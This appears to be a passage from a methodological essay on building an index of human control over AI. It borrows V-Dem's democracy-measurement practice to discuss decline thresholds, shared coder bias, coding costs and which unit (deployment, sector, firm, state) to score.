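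Scores for deployments can reveal this loss if the index also records each agency's supplier. Suppose every deployment scores 0.7 but would score 0.2 if its supplier withdrew. If the average is recalculated each year as if the largest supplier had withdrawn, it falls from 0.65 to 0.20 over the nine years, and the drop passes the 0.14 threshold in year 3.

The results below for all three histories are reasoned from the assumptions above, not from data, and real coders might do better or worse.

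| Unit | Caseworkers lose their skill | One supplier takes over | No loss, fewer overrules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Missed | Missed | No false alarm |
| Deployment, from rules and logs | Missed, unless coders treat fewer overrules as a warning | Missed | False alarm if coders treat fewer overrules as a warning |
| Deployment, with planted cases and supplier records | Year 5 | Year 3 | No false alarm |
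| Developer firm | Missed | Missed, and the score may rise | No false alarm |
| Economic sector | Year 6 | Year 5 | No false alarm |
| Nation-state | Missed, and the score may rise | Missed in the average | No false alarm |

### How far a score must fall

In *Episodes of regime transformation*, V-Dem researchers Maerz, Edgell and colleagues set out rules for when a series of small drops counts as autocratisation, a sustained move away from democracy. An episode starts when a country's score on V-Dem's electoral democracy index falls by at least 0.01 in one year, and it counts only if the total fall reaches 0.10. It ends if the score rises by 0.03 in a single year, rises by 0.10 over five years, or stays still for five years.

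The rules date the start of an episode to its first drop. Turkey's episode starts in 2007, seven years before democracy broke down there in 2014. But the start date can't serve as an early warning, because it is assigned only after a country has lost enough to qualify. A country losing 0.02 a year takes five years to qualify, and one losing 0.009 a year never does, although it would lose 0.18 in 20 years. The delay matters because 65 of the 84 episodes in democracies for which Maerz and colleagues know the outcome ended in breakdown.

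Nord and colleagues count 44 countries in such episodes in 2025, ten of them newly identified, and warn that the number may grow as later data push more countries over the threshold. They also publish a watchlist, and an index of human control should have one too, for units whose scores have started to fall but haven't yet dropped by 0.10.

The index should not copy V-Dem's thresholds, however. If each yearly score had an independent error of typical size 0.05, a unit that was really losing 0.02 a year would appear to gain 0.03 or more in about one year in four. Under V-Dem's rules, each of those apparent gains would end the episode of decline. The designer should set the thresholds from the index's own errors and, as V-Dem does in its *Episodes of Regime Transformation (ERT)* software package, let users try others.

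### Real declines and gloomier coders

A falling score may also mean that the coders have become more pessimistic. *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (Little and Meng, 2024) compared expert ratings of democracy with facts that need little judgement. It found little sign of a global decline in these facts, although expert scores had fallen modestly. Ruling parties had been losing elections at a fairly constant rate since the late 1990s, and leaders were not evading term limits more often. Governments were jailing more journalists, but fewer were being murdered. In the paper's model, the change in the average score equals the real change plus any change in a bias that all coders share, perhaps because they read the same alarming news.

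Leaders may instead have switched to subtler methods that experts notice but election results don't show. Little and Meng accept this possibility but reply that if the methods worked, leaders should be winning more often. In a later article, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* (2024), they note that both sides agree that democracy is eroding in at least some countries.

V-Dem's researchers answered with several tests. In *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2022, scores clearly fell in 32 countries, rose in 11 and did not clearly change in more than 100. Pessimism shared by all coders should have lowered scores nearly everywhere. But this test would miss pessimism that affected only coders who already had bad news to interpret. A second, stronger test relies on coders being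 able to revise their old ratings. Coders who had become more pessimistic should have lowered their past ratings too, but fewer than 1.4 per cent had changed any rating since 2019, and their changes were not consistently pessimistic. Knutsen and colleagues concede that if all of a country's coders became stricter together, V-Dem's measurement model probably could not correct for it.

Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025), in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, then ran an experiment with 334 of V-Dem's experts, 88 per cent of whom thought that global democracy had declined. About half answered a question about global democracy before rating the trend in their own country's democracy. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated that trend 0.04 lower than the others did, but this difference could easily be chance. They also rated the trend in their country's restaurants 0.08 lower, which was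 statistically significant. Marquardt and colleagues conclude that experts can keep a general mood out of judgements in their own field. That may be right, but the uncertainty range for the effect on democracy ratings runs from a fall of 0.11 to a rise of 0.02, so the effect could be as large as the one on restaurant ratings. The experiment also relied on one survey question, which is a much weaker influence than years of news.

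They also estimate how experts' moods relate to their ratings. Replacing the mostly pessimistic panel with an equally optimistic one would shift the predicted change in a typical indicator by about 0.07, so a neutral panel would shift it by roughly half that. This is small for any one country, but V-Dem's world average has fallen by only about 0.04 since 2012, so even a small shared bias could matter to the average. The comparison is rough because indicators and the index use different scales, and because declines in experts' own countries may have made them gloomy about the world.

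*Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (2024) supports a position between the two sides. It uses observable facts to predict the scores in three democracy indices and finds either no change or a modest decline that starts later than some of the indices suggest. The average decline in democracy may therefore be real but smaller than the expert scores imply.

An index of human control would be more exposed to mood, because news about AI changes quickly and all its coders would follow it. Scoring the history without a loss again each year, like reusing an old vignette, can show how far their standards have shifted. If coders scored that history 0.04 lower next year and real units 0.06 lower, only about 0.02 of the fall in the real units' scores would be a real decline.

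### Records to check coders against

Deployments have the best records for checking coders' scores. An agency can count the planted errors its reviewers catch, the refusals that tribunals overturn and the caseworkers who have decided cases unaided. For models, evaluators can repeat the same tests on each new version. Some American states require developers to report serious incidents, but a rise in reports may only mean that reporting has improved. Surveys of hiring and AI use cover most sectors, though they measure control only indirectly. For countries, coders can count the AI systems that courts and regulators have stopped, but a count of zero could mean either that the systems were sound or that nobody dared to challenge them.

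Records cannot replace judgement. According to Democratic Erosion's (2025) guide to these measures, subjective measures have more potential for bias, while objective ones may miss parts of the decline that are hard to measure. Knutsen and colleagues imagine a rule that a country is democratic if it has "democratic" in its name. Everyone would apply this rule the same way, but it would classify North Korea as democratic. A rule that an AI system is under human control if its manual specifies a human in the loop would be just as reliable and just as useless. In the first history, the caseworkers' right to overrule the model is an objective fact, but it stays the same for ten years, so a measure based on it alone would show no change.

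### What the coding costs

With 30 questions and five coders, each unit needs 150 ratings a round. The time below assumes ten minutes a rating.

| Units | Ratings | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| 12 firms | 1,800 | 300 |
| 180 states | 27,000 | 4,500 |
| 200 country-sectors, such as banking in Kenya | 30,000 | 5,000 |
| 1,000 sampled deployments | 150,000 | 25,000 |

The deployments would take one person about 15 years. There would also be 5,000 coder places to fill, close to the number of experts V-Dem has ever recruited, although one person could fill several. Planted cases and visits would add to this work.

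Recruitment can be harder when the questions span several fields, even if the number of ratings stays the same. Coppedge and colleagues report that V-Dem has used an average of 38 experts per country, because few people know more than two to four of its 15 topics. If an AI index's 30 questions covered law, software and staffing, it might need three groups of five coders for each unit instead of one. V-Dem pays its experts a small sum for each survey, and developers' former engineers may expect more.

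Language models would be cheaper. *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes* reports that two models, tested on V-Dem's questions, largely agreed with the experts for many countries, though not all. In an index of human control over AI, language models should at most find documents and pick out ratings for a person to check, because otherwise the index would depend on the systems it was meant to assess.

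### Three ways to spend 30,000 ratings

| Design | What the budget buys | Purpose it suits |
|---|---|---|
| One unit only | 200 country-sectors | Comparing many units of one kind |
| One main unit, with a sample from the level below | 120 country-sectors and 80 deployments | Tracking a slow decline |
| Parallel indices, never merged | 12 firms, 30 models, 50 states, 50 country-sectors and 58 deployments | Studying where control is changing, or serving users with different powers |

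A single unit gives the widest coverage and is the easiest to explain. It suits anyone with one decision to make, and it can require very few ratings. Michigan's legislators, for example, could have MiCARA scored with 150 ratings a year. But coders have no second set of scores they could use to find a loss that their unit misses.

The second design gives up 80 country-sectors to get that warning. If deployments vary as much as in the earlier example of a repeated sample, returning to the same 80 each year would measure the change in their average to within about 0.02. If caseworkers everywhere lost their skill as fast as in the first history, the sample could show it within a year or two, while a single deployment would need about five. But the sample is too small to score each sector. Even if all 80 deployments came from eight sectors, each sector's average would have an uncertainty of 0.08.

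When the two levels disagree, the index's compilers should publish both results and look for the reason. If the sectors' scores stay at 0.6 while the sampled deployments fall from 0.6 to 0.5, the sector coders may be missing something, or the sample may be unusual.

Parallel indices show each user the level she can act on. A customer can look up a developer, and a regulator can look up a sector. Researchers can also see whether control is falling in deployments while laws get stronger. But each index covers few units, and there is no overall figure. A minister could quote whichever index was rising, so the publisher should always release them together.

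### Signs that an index has the wrong unit

Coders' comments are often the earliest sign that a unit is the wrong size. V-Dem's questionnaire has a comments field at the end of each section, and an AI index could count the reasons coders give there. If a third of the coders who lower an agency's score blame its supplier, the agency is too small a unit to explain the change. Many scores falling in the same month would also suggest that the unit is too small. A unit is probably too large if its score stays flat while tribunals overturn more and more of the decisions made inside it.

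Disagreement between coders is another clue. Little and Meng report that when V-Dem coders answer the same question, their ratings typically have a standard deviation of 20 to 25 per cent of the scale. Coders of an invented history all have the same facts and the same boundary. If the standard deviation is 20 per cent of the scale for the invented history but 40 per cent for real units, the coders may be picturing different parts of the real unit, in which case more training in how to use the scale won't help.

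A designer who changes the unit should keep scoring the old one for at least a few years. V-Dem's reports used to identify declining countries by comparing each country's score with its score ten years earlier. When V-Dem adopted its episode rules in 2024, its counts stopped being fully comparable with those in earlier reports. Researchers can still apply the new rules to earlier years because V-Dem's country scores go back more than a century. An index that switched from firms to deployments could not do this, because it would have no earlier scores for deployments.
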